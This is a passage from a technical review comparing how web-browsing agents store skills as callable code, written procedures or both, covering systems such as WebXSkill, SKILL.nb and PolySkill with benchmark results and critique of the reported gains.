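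Written procedures are also harder to test. Jiang and colleagues consider determinism the main advantage of code skills, since ordinary software tests work on a program that gives the same output for the same input. Testing a written procedure requires a model to follow it, and the result may change on a second attempt or with a different model.

Translating a function into a written procedure loses the most when the function does something a model does badly or slowly without code. For example, `extract_product_data` copies the shop's whole product table. A written procedure could specify where the table is and what to read, but the agent would have to go through the rows itself.

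In return, the agent can respond to what it sees. If the order already has an invoice, the page no longer offers an "Invoice" button. The function would wait for the button and then fail, but the agent can skip to step 5. The agent may also avoid some silent mistakes. For example, if it were following the steps of `update_product_quantity`, it would notice if it had not yet changed the quantity.

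A code function could have the same flexibility if it called a language model before each action, but Hajimiri and colleagues point out that this would remove most of the efficiency that justified using a function. A written procedure also loses that efficiency. The shipping routine takes six clicks, so following it as a written procedure requires at least six model calls, while using the function requires one.

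### Results with GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano

GPT-5 had a higher success rate when it read the skills as written procedures than when it ran the original functions or had no skills. Running the functions had been slightly worse than having no skills. The pattern did not hold for GPT-5-nano, and Lou and colleagues conclude that a weak model may do better with functions it can call.

The number of decisions each form requires may explain the difference between the models. Suppose, for illustration, that a model chooses the right click 85% of the time. It would complete all six clicks of the shipping routine in about 38% of attempts (0.85<sup>6</sup>), while a model that is right 98% of the time would do so in about 89%. The function requires only one correct decision, to call it with the right number, and the rest depends on the code. A model can often recover from a wrong click, but the example shows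 why switching from code to written procedures could hurt a weak model more. Studies of written skills outside the browser, such as Huang and colleagues' experiments on ALFWorld, also found that stronger models benefited more.

Lou and colleagues therefore recommend translation when a developer can't afford to build a library with a strong model. A cheap model can write the functions, and a strong model can then use them as text. The advice is sensible for a library like SkillWeaver's, which had passed only weak tests and contained many functions that agents never used. The experiment did not include WALT's programs or the human-made interfaces, and those interfaces already helped GPT-5 a great deal in their original form.

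### Four formats on one shopping site

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison a year earlier while developing ASI. Unlike AWM, ASI tests its skills and adds them to the agent's actions instead of its memory, so Wang and colleagues varied these two features separately on the WebArena shop, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The shop has 187 single-site tasks, so their percentages can be converted into numbers of tasks.

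| Skills | Where the agent finds them | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified text | Memory | 32.6% | 61 |
| Verified code | Memory | 36.4% | 68 |
| Verified text | Memory | 39.0% | 73 |
| Verified code | Actions | 40.1% | 75 |

For the third row, a model translated ASI's verified functions into text. The agent read this text but could not call any functions, and it completed only two fewer tasks than the agent that could call them.

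A difference of two tasks is far too small to show that callable code is better. If outcomes changed as often here as in Gan and colleagues' audit, chance alone would typically shift the total by about six tasks. The five-task difference between code and text in memory is also within that range. Only the differences between unverified text and the last two rows, 12 and 14 tasks, are clearly larger.

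Even those may be too large. In the main ASI results, AWM, which also stores unverified text, completed 65 tasks (34.8%) on the same site, only eight fewer than verified text.

In the second row, which is based on a small sample, the agent had verified code in memory that it could read but not run. Wang and colleagues saw many cases in which it tried to call a function anyway and failed. They concluded that text is the better format for memory, and code for actions. Pasting in the source code is therefore not enough when a developer wants an agent to read a skill.

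The first and third rows suggest a reason to write a function even if the agent will only read it. Wang and colleagues compared AWM's procedures with ASI's functions and found that the text often had redundant steps and unclear boundaries. One procedure combined searching for a product with adding it to the wish list, which is poor guidance when the user wants the product in the cart. Another was written for gaming accessories, though its steps would work for any product. ASI's `search_product` only searches, and it takes the search term as an argument. Writing a function forces the model to decide what varies and where the routine ends, and the test then removes functions that don't work. A procedure translated from a function that passed can keep its clear scope and working steps.

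Callable code did much better than text on some longer tasks that Wang and colleagues designed, such as changing the billing and shipping addresses after a move. They scored each run by the share of intermediate goals it reached.

| Site | No skills | AWM (text) | ASI (callable code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 41.7% | 68.3% | 100.0% |
| Shop administration | 58.0% | 74.0% | 91.0% |
| Forum | 33.3% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
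| GitLab | 33.3% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Map | 40.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |

In the address task, the agent with text finished in 27 steps and the agent with code finished in four. These tasks repeat the same routines several times, which favours functions, and the text came from AWM and was unverified. The results show that callable functions can help with a long, repetitive task, but not how well the same functions would have worked if translated into written procedures.

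### Why text might beat the code it came from

The two translation experiments gave conflicting results on whether text or callable code is better, but they tested very different functions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used functions it had written itself, which had completed a real task in testing. GPT-5 used functions from a weaker model, which had entered the library if a call produced no error. Both results fit the expectation that translation helps most when the code is unreliable.

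Lou and colleagues attribute GPT-5's gain to transparency and flexibility. The model cannot see a function's steps once the function starts running, but it can read a written procedure beforehand and then follow some steps, change others or ignore the procedure entirely.

Readability alone probably doesn't explain the gain. SkillWeaver's agent already saw each function's docstring when it decided what to call. Where a docstring described the procedure well, GPT-4.1 was supposed to reuse it, so the agent read mostly the same words in both conditions. For those functions, the main change was that GPT-5 could no longer call the code.

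Translating the skills from code into text could have helped by preventing errors, since SkillWeaver's agent sometimes wasted steps on wrong calls to overly specific functions. The agent was also required to use any matching function, which probably caused some unnecessary calls. A written procedure can still mislead an agent, but reading it doesn't run code that could click the wrong button or raise an error.

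Avoiding bad calls can explain why text beat code, but not why text beat having no skills, because an agent without skills makes no bad calls. If that second gain is real, the text must have given GPT-5 useful information, such as where to find the shop's orders. Some of this information may have come from GPT-4.1 and not from the function. The prerequisites in the shipping example may well come from GPT-4.1's training data about online shops. A useful control would have GPT-4.1 write a procedure from the function's name alone. If GPT-5 did equally well with that procedure, the stored code would have contributed little.

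*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) also compares text with code, using a system that can store each step of a routine as either or both. On 258 difficult tasks from WebArena-Verified, a text-only version of the system completed 33.3% and a code-only version 31.0%, a difference of six tasks. Both did worse than the full system. Updates to the stored routines caused new failures less often in the text-only version (8.8%, compared with 14.7% for code). The results again suggest that text can roughly match code in success rate, though the text was not translated from the code.

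### Written steps on a redesigned site

Neither Lou and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested their translations after a site had changed, although robustness to such changes is one of the best reasons to drop selectors. Experiments with other kinds of text show that written procedures can also become outdated.

El Hattami and colleagues moved all 180 of WebArena's GitLab tasks from version 15 to version 18.9. On the new version, AWM completed 88 tasks when it started with an empty memory, but only 62 when it used procedures it had learned on the old version. ReasoningBank, which stores reasoning strategies as text, fell from 90 to 70 in the same comparison. Both drops are far larger than chance would usually produce. All the systems did better on the new version than on the old one when they started with an empty memory, so the new version itself was not harder.

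El Hattami and colleagues concluded from the logs that the old memories often contained click identifiers or steps that depended on the page's geometry. Lou and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to leave out these details, and the result supports that rule. It also shows that a skill stored as text isn't durable if the text refers to elements by number. The test didn't include an agent without memory, so it can't show whether outdated text was worse than none.

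*SkillShift-Bench* reports a similar result. AWM's loss on the new site versions was between WALT's and ASI's. Averaged over all six conditions, AWM completed 35.3% of tasks and ASI 36.3%. On this evidence, the kind of text AWM uses is about as vulnerable to site changes as code.

A translation without identifiers should survive some site changes better than others. If the shop renamed "Ship" to "Create shipment", the function would fail, but most models could guess which button step 5 means. If Magento returned the user to the order automatically after an invoice, step 4 would become unnecessary and the agent could skip it. But if orders moved from the Sales menu to another menu, step 1 would send the agent to the wrong place. *SkillShift-Bench* has paired site versions, so researchers could test this directly by running the old functions, their translations and an agent without skills on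 the new version.

### Is the translation true to the code?

Lou and colleagues publish their instructions and one example, but do not report checking the other translations. A translator can leave out a step, add one, or attach a condition to the wrong action. Long functions with loops and conditions present the most opportunities for these errors, and SkillWeaver's library has many such functions.

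*Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence* (2026) describes a way to check whether a written skill leaves out important steps from the original code. Its system, Code2Skill, turns code from 19,769 GitHub repositories into written skills. A model then tries to rebuild the code from each skill without seeing the original, and the system compares the result with the source. If an important step is missing from the text, the model is unlikely to reproduce it. Slightly more than a million skills passed. Giving models access to them raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 42.9 to 47.9, with the clearest gains in coding. These figures don't show how much the check itself contributed.

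For web skills, the comparison would have to ignore selectors and waits, since the translator leaves them out on purpose. It would still detect a missing click or a lost condition. It would not detect the missing "Submit Shipment", because both the function and the text omit it. Only a run on the actual site could reveal that problem, so it makes sense to verify a function before translating it, as Wang and colleagues did.

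Lou and colleagues used only GPT-4.1 as the translator, so the effect of using other models is also untested. A different model might add more knowledge of its own, keep more of the detail or make more mistakes. A stronger model would not necessarily translate better, just as the strongest model in Huang and colleagues' spreadsheet tests did not write the best skills.

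## Skills that keep code and written steps together

Replacing a function with written steps makes the skill slower to run, so some systems store both. The agent can run the function with one model call when the page is as expected, and otherwise read the steps and follow them itself.

Trying the function first could reduce the number of model calls. Suppose a routine takes *n* clicks, its function succeeds with probability *q*, and the agent follows the written steps only if the function fails. The agent then needs 1 + (1 − *q*)*n* model calls on average. The shipping routine takes six clicks, and WebXSkill's checked skills ran successfully about 77% of the time, so at that rate the agent would need about 2.4 calls instead of six. This assumes that the agent notices every failure and can continue from whatever state the function left behind.

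Written steps are also useful when an obstacle appears while a script is running. A maintainer can correct a selector after a redesign, but *SkillShift-Bench* points out that nobody can repair a stored script in advance for such an obstacle.

### How WebXSkill builds a skill

WebXSkill starts from recordings made by SynthAgent, a separate system that explores a website and invents tasks for an agent to attempt. Wang and colleagues used 2,500 of these tasks for WebArena and 600 for WebVoyager. Their method doesn't need to explore the sites itself, but it depends on SynthAgent having done so.

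A language model reads each recording, including the page addresses, actions and the agent's reasoning. It looks for sequences of three to six actions that would be useful in other tasks. It then replaces concrete values with parameters and writes a line of guidance for every action. The table paraphrases a skill that searches the WebArena shop and takes one parameter, `query`.

| Guidance for the agent | Action for the program |
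|---|---|
| Focus the main search field | Click the input field with the ID "search" |
| Type the search term, replacing any existing text | Enter `query` in the same field |
| Submit the search with the Search button | Click the submit button labelled "Search" |

To avoid duplicates, the model also receives the 20 most similar skills already in the library. If a new skill serves the same goal as an existing one or shares at least 70% of its steps, the model has to skip the new skill or update the existing one. The library consists of the 591 skills that pass this stage and then run in a test environment.

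GPT-5 completed more tasks with a larger library. With the 105 skills the method produced from a quarter of the recordings, it completed 62.8% of the 154 WebArena tasks. With the library built from all the recordings, it completed 69.5%. To check whether the invented tasks were too similar to the test tasks, Wang and colleagues removed 196 recordings that resembled a test task and rebuilt the library. GPT-5 completed only one task fewer, so near-copies of the test tasks don't explain the result.

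### Running the program or reading the steps

The developer can offer these skills to the agent in two ways. In grounded mode, each skill is a function that the agent can call, and the framework performs all of the skill's actions. The agent can read the skill's guidance before calling it. In guided mode, the agent sees a list of skills and activates one by name. The framework then shows the steps with an example action for each, and the agent carries them out itself.

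One published example shows the benefit of guided mode. GPT-5 had to change the shipping address of an order in the shop's administration pages. It activated a skill with five steps, filled in the street, city and postcode, and saved the form. The steps did not mention the drop-down list for the state, which still had its old value. GPT-5 noticed this, opened the form again and selected New York.

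The table gives the success rates that Wang and colleagues report for each mode.

| Benchmark | Model | No skills | Grounded | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-5 | 59.7% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| WebArena | Qwen3.5-122B | 45.5% | 48.7% | 53.9% |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | not reported | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| WebArena | Qwen3.5-9B | not reported | 44.2% | 49.4% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 71.9% | 86.1% | 82.7% |
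| WebVoyager | Qwen3.6-35B | not reported | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| WebVoyager | Qwen3.5-9B | not reported | 71.9% | 84.9% |

GPT-5's totals in the two modes differed by one task on WebArena. Qwen3.5-122B completed eight more tasks in guided mode than in grounded mode. If outcomes changed as often here as in the audit by Gan and colleagues, chance alone would typically shift the total by five or six tasks, so a difference of eight is weak evidence. The clearest difference is for Qwen3.5-9B on WebVoyager, where guided mode scored 13 points higher, or about 60 tasks.

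Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models do better when they run the program and weaker ones when they follow the steps. In the runs they read, Qwen3.5-122B recovered less reliably than GPT-5 when a program failed. A model's size is a poor guide to which mode suits it, though. Qwen3.6-35B is smaller and newer than Qwen3.5-122B, but it scored higher on WebArena in both modes and did slightly better running the program (grounded mode) than following the steps.

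Guided mode may not explain all of Qwen3.5-122B's improvement. The model activated a skill in only 21.4% of tasks, or 33 of the 154, yet it completed 13 more tasks than it did without skills. The guidance would have had to be extremely effective in those 33 tasks to produce the whole gain. The list of available skills may have helped the model choose an approach even when it activated none of them, and chance may also have contributed.

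The best mode could also depend on the site. With GPT-5, grounded mode completed 29 tasks on the shop, compared with 26 for guided mode, but guided mode completed 28 on the administration pages, compared with 23 for grounded mode. This is consistent with the programs running much more reliably on the shop. However, an agent with no skills that could take up to three actions per step also completed 28 of the 35 administration tasks, so guidance may not explain the higher score there.

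### What the guidance adds to a function call

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept grounded mode but removed the guidance for each step. GPT-5 completed 14 fewer tasks, and its success rate fell from 69.5% to 60.4%, almost the same as with no skills. Its usage rate for the functions still rose slightly, from 70.8% to 73.4%.

The guidance may mainly have helped GPT-5 choose the right function and understand what it would do, more than it helped the agent take over when a program failed. GPT-5 lost six tasks on the shop, where the programs were most reliable, and only one on the administration pages, where they were least reliable. The numbers for each site are small, but if this explanation is right, good descriptions are worth writing even for functions that seldom fail.

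### Letting the model choose

Letting the model choose between code and written steps each time gave worse results than either fixed mode. With this choice, GPT-5 completed 66.2% of the WebArena tasks and Qwen3.5-122B completed 42.2%, which is five tasks fewer than Qwen completed with no skills.

Both models chose to run the program (grounded mode) in more than 96% of cases, so Qwen almost always used the mode that suited it less. It also completed ten fewer tasks than when grounded mode was its only option, so the longer list of options may itself have been a distraction. A developer would do better to test each model in both modes and select the better one in advance.

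### Why the translation experiment pointed the other way

Lou and colleagues translated SkillWeaver's functions into text and found that this helped GPT-5 but not GPT-5-nano. They concluded that weak models may need functions they can call, whereas the WebXSkill results suggest that written guidance works better for weaker models. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

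The quality of the functions is probably enough to explain the GPT-5 results. SkillWeaver's functions had lowered GPT-5's success rate, so the model could gain from no longer calling them. WebXSkill's functions had raised its success rate, so replacing them with written steps could add little. WebXSkill also shows the steps in both modes, so its agent never had to call a function without knowing which steps it contained.

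The findings on weaker models may conflict because the models were not equally weak. Without skills, GPT-5-nano's success rate in SkillWeaver's framework was less than a third of GPT-5's, while Qwen3.5-122B's on the WebXSkill tasks was about three quarters of GPT-5's. A middling model may follow a few described clicks correctly but still be bad at working out why a program failed partway through. A very weak model may get the clicks wrong too, so it would gain most from letting the program do them. Consistent with this, the weakest model that Guo and colleagues tested on WebArena gained the most from callable functions.

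The written steps also differed. Lou and colleagues had selectors removed from the text, and many of SkillWeaver's functions contain loops and conditions that are hard to follow by hand. WebXSkill's routines are short, and each step comes with an example action. Running GPT-5-nano in both of WebXSkill's modes with the same library would show whether the model or the text matters more.

### SKILL.nb and the choice at every step

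In WebXSkill, the developer chooses one mode for a whole run, while SKILL.nb, from El Hattami and colleagues, can run one step of a routine as code and leave the next to the agent. It stores each routine as a notebook, a common file format that combines text, runnable code and its output. Every step has a short statement of its purpose, a written procedure and sometimes code. Two small tests, called gates, check the page before and after the step.

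When the agent reaches a step, SKILL.nb proceeds as follows:

1. It checks the first gate. If the page is not as expected, the agent tries to fix the problem.
2. If the step has code, it runs the code and checks the second gate.
3. If that gate fails or there is no code, the agent follows the written procedure, and the gate checks the page again.
4. If the procedure also fails, the agent works from the statement of purpose alone.

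If at least a quarter of the steps have caused trouble, the agent plans the rest of the task afresh.

One published notebook creates a merge request in GitLab, which is a proposal to merge one branch of a project's code into another. After the step that opens the form, the gate checks the page's address and whether the page has the heading "New merge request" and fields for the two branches. In one recorded run, the browser was still on the project's main page, so the gate stopped the code before it could continue on the wrong page.

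Gates can expose silent mistakes like those of SkillWeaver's `update_product_quantity` if someone has written the right test. But if a gate wrongly reports a failure after the code has submitted a form, the agent may follow the procedure and submit the form again.

### How evidence turns a step into code

A new routine is provisional, and SKILL.nb uses records of earlier runs to decide what happens to it. Four numbers can trigger a review:

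- the number of similar earlier runs, for releasing the routine for general use;
- the number of successful runs that support a particular step, for giving that step code;
- the number of repairs to a step, for removing its code and going back to the written procedure;
- the cost of repairs across the routine, for retiring it.

The last number is an average over the steps. Each step's value is the number of tokens maintenance agents spent repairing it, divided by the most tokens spent on any single repair in earlier logs, and capped at 1. The cap prevents one troublesome step from causing a long routine that otherwise works to be retired.

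SKILL.nb sets the thresholds for these numbers by replaying earlier decisions. It accepts a threshold only if a cautious estimate of the share of harmful decisions, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, is at most 5%. With *n* earlier cases and no harmful decisions, this estimate is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* ≈ 1.645

It falls below 5% only when *n* is at least 52. A type of routine or step with fewer cases therefore can't get its own threshold, however well it has worked, and its cases go to a maintenance review. The rule also blends each group's threshold with the one for all groups combined, giving the group's own value a weight of *n*/(*n* + 2). That weight is already 96% at 52 cases, so the blending makes little difference with the published settings.

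The thresholds for adding and removing code seem to matter. On 258 difficult WebArena-Verified tasks, El Hattami and colleagues tried a lenient fixed rule that gave a step code after three supporting runs and removed it only after five repairs. After three rounds of tasks, the success rate was 27.1%, compared with 38.3% for learned thresholds. Updates broke previously working tasks in 22.0% of checks, compared with 3.3% for learned thresholds. A stricter rule, which required five supporting runs and removed code after two repairs, broke far fewer tasks, but its success rate stayed at about 31%.

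SKILL.nb completed 53.7% of the 812 WebArena-Verified tasks, compared with 49.8% for ReasoningBank and 46.4% for AWM. CodeAct, an agent that acts by writing code but keeps no library, completed 38.3%. All four used GPT 5.3 Codex in the same test setup. SKILL.nb's lead over ReasoningBank is about 32 tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.029).

SKILL.nb's routines were also more consistent. El Hattami and colleagues took the tasks each system had solved and ran them three more times with reworded instructions and different starting pages, without letting the system update its library. SKILL.nb solved 91.7% of its tasks all three times, compared with 76.2% for ReasoningBank and 71.6% for AWM.

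On the difficult tasks, the full version of the system completed 38.4%, about five points more than the text-only version and seven more than the code-only version. It fell back from code or worked from text in 18% of tasks. Removing the gates lowered the completion rate to 32.6%, and updates then broke working tasks in 18.6% of checks. Storing both forms therefore seems to have limited use without a reliable way to tell when the code has failed.

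### Moving 180 tasks to a newer GitLab

El Hattami and colleagues also tested SKILL.nb in the GitLab migration, where old memories had hurt the performance of AWM and ReasoningBank. They used GitLab's official procedure to upgrade the server from version 15.7 to 16.11 and 18.9, so the projects and users stayed the same while the pages changed.

For example, to open a project's history in version 15.7, a user clicks a link that shows the number of commits, such as "48 Commits". Version 16.11 has a separate "History" button instead, and version 18.9 moves that button and gives it a fixed identifier for automated tests. A program that looks for the old link would fail in the later versions, but the instruction to open the commit history would still make sense.

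Each system first attempted the 180 tasks on version 15.7 and built a library. El Hattami and colleagues saved a copy of that library and used it for the same tasks on the newer versions. They restored the copy before every task, so the system couldn't use anything it had learned from earlier tasks on the newer versions. For comparison, each system also started with an empty library on each newer version and learned as it went. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

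| GitLab version | Library | AWM | ReasoningBank | SKILL.nb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.11 | Empty at the start | 87 (48.3%) | 93 (51.7%) | 111 (61.7%) |
| 16.11 | Saved from 15.7 | 61 (33.9%) | 74 (41.1%) | 108 (60.0%) |
| 18.9 | Empty at the start | 88 (48.9%) | 90 (50.0%) | 110 (61.1%) |
| 18.9 | Saved from 15.7 | 62 (34.4%) | 70 (38.9%) | 111 (61.7%) |

The old library hurt the other two systems on both new versions but made little difference to SKILL.nb, which solved three fewer tasks on version 16.11 and one more on version 18.9. Both changes are small enough to be chance. El Hattami and colleagues say this result is consistent with gates detecting outdated code and the agent falling back to the text.

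This is good evidence that SKILL.nb's old routines did little harm, but weaker evidence that they helped, because there was no run with the library switched off. The success rates also don't show how many old steps still ran as code. If most failed their gates, GPT 5.3 Codex may have solved the tasks largely by itself, working from short statements of purpose.

The system had built the saved library from the same tasks it was about to repeat, an advantage that a real library would often lack. This makes the losses for AWM and ReasoningBank more striking. For SKILL.nb, a library built from the same 180 tasks helped no more than starting again and learning on the new site.

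The test left out code-only systems such as ASI and SkillWeaver, as well as the text-only and code-only versions of SKILL.nb. It therefore supports the design as a whole but does not show whether the gates, the fallback or repairs during a task contributed most to the result. It also covered only one application and did not add pop-ups, which in *SkillShift-Bench* hurt performance far more than a new site version did.

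### DRIVE: different knowledge in each form

WebXSkill and SKILL.nb store the same routine as both code and text, while DRIVE uses code for operating pages and text for lessons about reasoning. One DRIVE function fills in an address form whose state and postcode fields depend on each other. A written lesson might cover an agent that opened a product page when the search results already answered the question. The lesson describes the mistake, the better approach and a way to check the next attempt.

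Liu and colleagues tested written lessons and functions, separately and together, with GPT-4.1, running the same 100 WebArena tasks three times in each setting. The average success rate was 42.3% without skills, 48.0% with written lessons, 47.7% with functions and 52.3% with both. The combined gain of 10.0 points is close to the sum of the separate gains, 11.1 points, as would be expected if the two forms prevent different errors. The gain in DRIVE's main test was smaller, at 7.3 points.

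After a failed run, DRIVE uses a language model to decide whether a new lesson or a better function is needed. The model's decisions matched those of human reviewers only 69.1% of the time. On a set of 150 tasks, the success rate was 49.3% with skills based on the model's decisions and 54.0% with skills based on the human decisions. Deliberately reversing the model's decisions gave 44.7%, slightly less than the 46.0% with no skills from failed runs.

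### Code inside a SKILL.md folder

The Agent Skills format also allows both forms, since a skill's folder can hold scripts alongside the written instructions. How the agent uses them depends on the product, not the format. If SKILL.md contains a block of code, the agent may run it as written, change it first or ignore it, unless the product enforces exact execution.

El Hattami and colleagues designed SKILL.nb as an extension of this format. Their software finds a notebook the same way it finds a SKILL.md file, and reads only the opening description until the agent needs more. The notebook keeps the code together with its gates, output and screenshots, so a maintainer can see which code ran and where it failed. However, SKILL.md files are smaller than notebooks and easier to compare between versions. A notebook's screenshots can also contain passwords or other private data, which the operator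 has to remove.

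## Whether skills carry over to other websites

A skill library is easiest to reuse for a new task on a site the agent already knows, which is what most skill experiments test. Reuse is harder on an unfamiliar site of the same kind, such as a second online shop, and hardest on an unrelated kind of site, such as when an agent that learned its skills on shops has to book a flight. Stored code has the same problems on a new site as after a redesign, but usually more of them, because almost every label and page address is different.

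Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks on 137 websites and three test sets, called cross-task, cross-website and cross-domain. *Beyond Domains* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested three code-skill systems on 60 Mind2Web tasks and found that agents reused fewer skills as the sites became less similar to those they had learned on.

Some claims about generalisation are about whether a method works on many sites, rather than whether skills carry over between them. In *SkillWeaver*, Zheng and colleagues discuss "generalization across website", but they explored each site separately and built a new library for it. Their results show that the same method works on nine different sites, but no function learned on one site had to work on another.

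### From WebArena's copies to live sites

Wang and colleagues did move skills between sites when they tested ASI. The agent learned skills on WebArena's copies of websites, then worked on live sites of the same kind, moving from the shop to Target, the forum to Reddit and OpenStreetMap to Google Maps. They left out the shop's administration pages and GitLab for safety. Each pair of sites had ten tasks that only required finding information, such as finding women's shoes under $25. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets. In the last two rows, the agent could also learn new skills on the live site.

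| Skills | Target | Reddit | Google Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% (5.4) | 40.0% (4.8) | 63.3% (7.4) |
| AWM (written procedures) | 80.0% (5.0) | 56.7% (4.8) | 100.0% (6.2) |
| ASI (code skills) | 90.0% (3.4) | 76.7% (4.4) | 93.3% (4.4) |
| AWM, still learning | 80.0% (5.4) | 63.3% (5.8) | 100.0% (7.2) |
| ASI, still learning | 90.0% (3.2) | 76.7% (4.0) | 93.3% (4.2) |

ASI's function `search_product` worked on Target without changes. Its three actions work on almost every shop's site, and the agent passes in the search box's current element number, so nothing in the function is specific to the original shop. However, this same reliance on element numbers made many of ASI's functions fail when a page reloaded.

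The sorting function `sort_by_listings` did not carry over from WebArena's shop to Target. It picks an option from a drop-down menu, but Target opens a sidebar for sorting. Changing the function's arguments could not fix this, because the two sites require different actions. Wang and colleagues report that the agent usually noticed the mismatch and rarely tried to call such functions.

Written procedures did better than code only on Google Maps. Wang and colleagues suggest that text is more flexible, which is plausible for maps. An agent can follow an instruction to enter two places and choose a means of transport on any map site, whereas a function works only if the site has the controls it was written for. On Target, many tasks were product searches. The agent could already do most of these without help, so text did not raise its success rate, but the `search_product` function saved steps.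 It is less clear why code did better on Reddit, where the tasks involved finding a forum and reading recent posts.

These differences are too small to support much explanation. On Target, ASI leads AWM by a single task. On Google Maps, AWM leads by less than one task, which is possible because agents earned partial credit for reaching intermediate goals in the longer tasks. Across all three sites, ASI's success rate was significantly higher than that of the agent without skills (*p* < 0.001), but not significantly higher than AWM's (*p* = 0.17). However, ASI needed significantly fewer steps than AWM.

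Learning on the live site changed only one success rate, AWM's on Reddit. Ten tasks per site gave the agents little opportunity to learn.

### PolySkill: one name, several implementations

*PolySkill* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) addresses the problem that `sort_by_listings` illustrates. Two shops may both let users sort products but require different clicks. PolySkill therefore stores what a skill does separately from how to do it on each site. Programmers call this polymorphism, meaning the same function call runs different code depending on what it applies to.

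For each kind of site, PolySkill has an abstract class, which is a list of functions with their names and arguments but mostly no code. The class for shops looks roughly like this:

```
AbstractShoppingSite:
    search_product(query)              (no code)
    add_to_cart(item, quantity)        (no code)
    checkout()                         (no code)
    purchase_item(query):
        item = search_product(query)
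        add_to_cart(item)
        checkout()
```

The last function has code because it only calls the other three. It comes from *Teaching AI Agents to Learn Generalizable Skills via Polymorphism*, an explanation of the method by Uniphore, the company where two of the researchers work.

When the agent learns a skill on Amazon, the language model first adds the function's name and arguments to the abstract class. It then writes the code for Amazon in a separate class, `AmazonWebsite`. Suppose the agent next visits Walmart's online shop for the first time:

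1. It recognises the site as a shop and retrieves `AbstractShoppingSite`. The class contains no clicks for Walmart, but it lists what the agent should learn there.
2. The agent searches for a product with primitive actions. If the judge approves the run, the model writes Walmart's version of `search_product` and tests it by repeating the task, as in ASI.
3. The agent learns `add_to_cart` in the same way. The clicks may differ from Amazon's, but the name and arguments stay the same.
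4. Once the agent has also learned `checkout`, it can call `purchase_item` on Walmart without any new code.

The agent therefore still has to work out how to search and buy the first time it uses each shop. It carries over a list of useful skills and any routines that combine them. The shared arguments can also be a limitation. If Walmart requires a size, `add_to_cart(item, quantity)` has no way to pass one, and adding an argument would affect every routine that calls the function.

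The example in Yu and colleagues' released code is less complete. Its combined function, `find_and_purchase`, takes both a search term and a product ID, so the caller must know which product to buy before the search runs.

### Results on unseen sites

Yu and colleagues tested PolySkill on Mind2Web with four models, using a language model as the judge. The fixed library contains only skills from the training sites. In the versions that keep learning, the agent also adds skills while working on the test tasks.

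| Model | Test sites | No skills | PolySkill, fixed | ASI, still learning | PolySkill, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Same kind | 56.2% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | New kind | 62.3% | 60.1% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Same kind | 64.4% | 64.9% | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | New kind | 66.2% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Same kind | 38.1% | 37.2% | 40.1% | 41.8% |
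| Qwen3-Coder | New kind | 37.5% | 35.9% | 38.7% | 39.9% |
| GLM-4.5 | Same kind | 44.2% | 44.7% | 46.2% | 47.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | New kind | 43.7% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 46.0% |

The fixed library made little difference on new sites of a familiar kind. Its effect ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.4, or two or three of the 177 tasks. On new kinds of site, three of the four models did worse with the library. This fits PolySkill's design, in which an abstract class has no code for a site the agent has never used.

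Unrelated skills may also have distracted the agent. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only the PolySkill skills from the same kind of site, its success rate rose from 57.6% to 58.9%. With ASI skills, the same restriction raised its success rate from 54.9% to 57.0%. The restriction made no difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

PolySkill helped more when the agent could keep learning on the test site. On new sites of a familiar kind, it then beat the agent without skills by 1.8 to 5.1 points. Some of that gain comes from learning on the test site, which ASI's agent could also do, and PolySkill beat ASI by 0.9 to 2.6 points. Each of these leads over ASI could be due to chance, but PolySkill was ahead with all four models and on both kinds of test site, so its abstract classes probably help the agent learn a new site a little faster.

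The GPT-4.1 results for new kinds of site contain an inconsistency. The paper's table gives 62.3% for the agent without skills, but the gains printed next to the other scores imply a baseline of 60.2%. PolySkill's gain is 1.1 points over the first figure and 3.2 points over the second.

The paper's abstract reports much larger gains, of up to 9.4% on Mind2Web and 13.9% on unseen websites. The 9.4% gain is the rise from 53.8% to 63.2% with GPT-4.1 on new tasks on familiar sites. The only result that matches the 13.9% gain is the WebArena average with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rose from 45.6% to 59.5%. That average does not separate familiar sites from unfamiliar ones, so neither figure is good evidence of transfer to unseen sites.

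### What one shop teaches about another

Yu and colleagues tested transfer more directly by having the PolySkill agent explore shops without assigned tasks. With GPT-4.1, the agent spent 50 iterations on one shop, and its library was then tested on all three. In a further run, the agent had 150 iterations and could choose which shop to explore. The table gives the success rates, with the reported skill usage in brackets.

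| Shop explored | WebArena shop | Amazon | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 47.3% | 60.5% |
| WebArena shop | 42.3% (14.9%) | 50.2% (3.3%) | 61.2% (2.8%) |
| Amazon | 38.1% (2.7%) | 69.5% (48.3%) | 61.5% (3.0%) |
| Target | 38.0% (2.1%) | 48.5% (3.5%) | 77.0% (52.1%) |
| All three | 43.1% (14.6%) | 66.7% (36.4%) | 75.2% (19.4%) |

Exploring Amazon raised the success rate by 22.2 points on Amazon but by only 1.0 on Target. The largest gain on a shop other than the one explored was 2.9 points, on Amazon after exploring WebArena's shop, which is one or two of Amazon's 50 tasks. Agents almost never used skills from one shop on the others, even with a shared abstract class.

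Exploring all three shops together did not clearly help either. The combined library scored slightly higher than a separate library on WebArena's shop and slightly lower on the two live ones. The three separate libraries, built with the same total of 150 iterations, scored 42.3%, 69.5% and 77.0% on their own shops.

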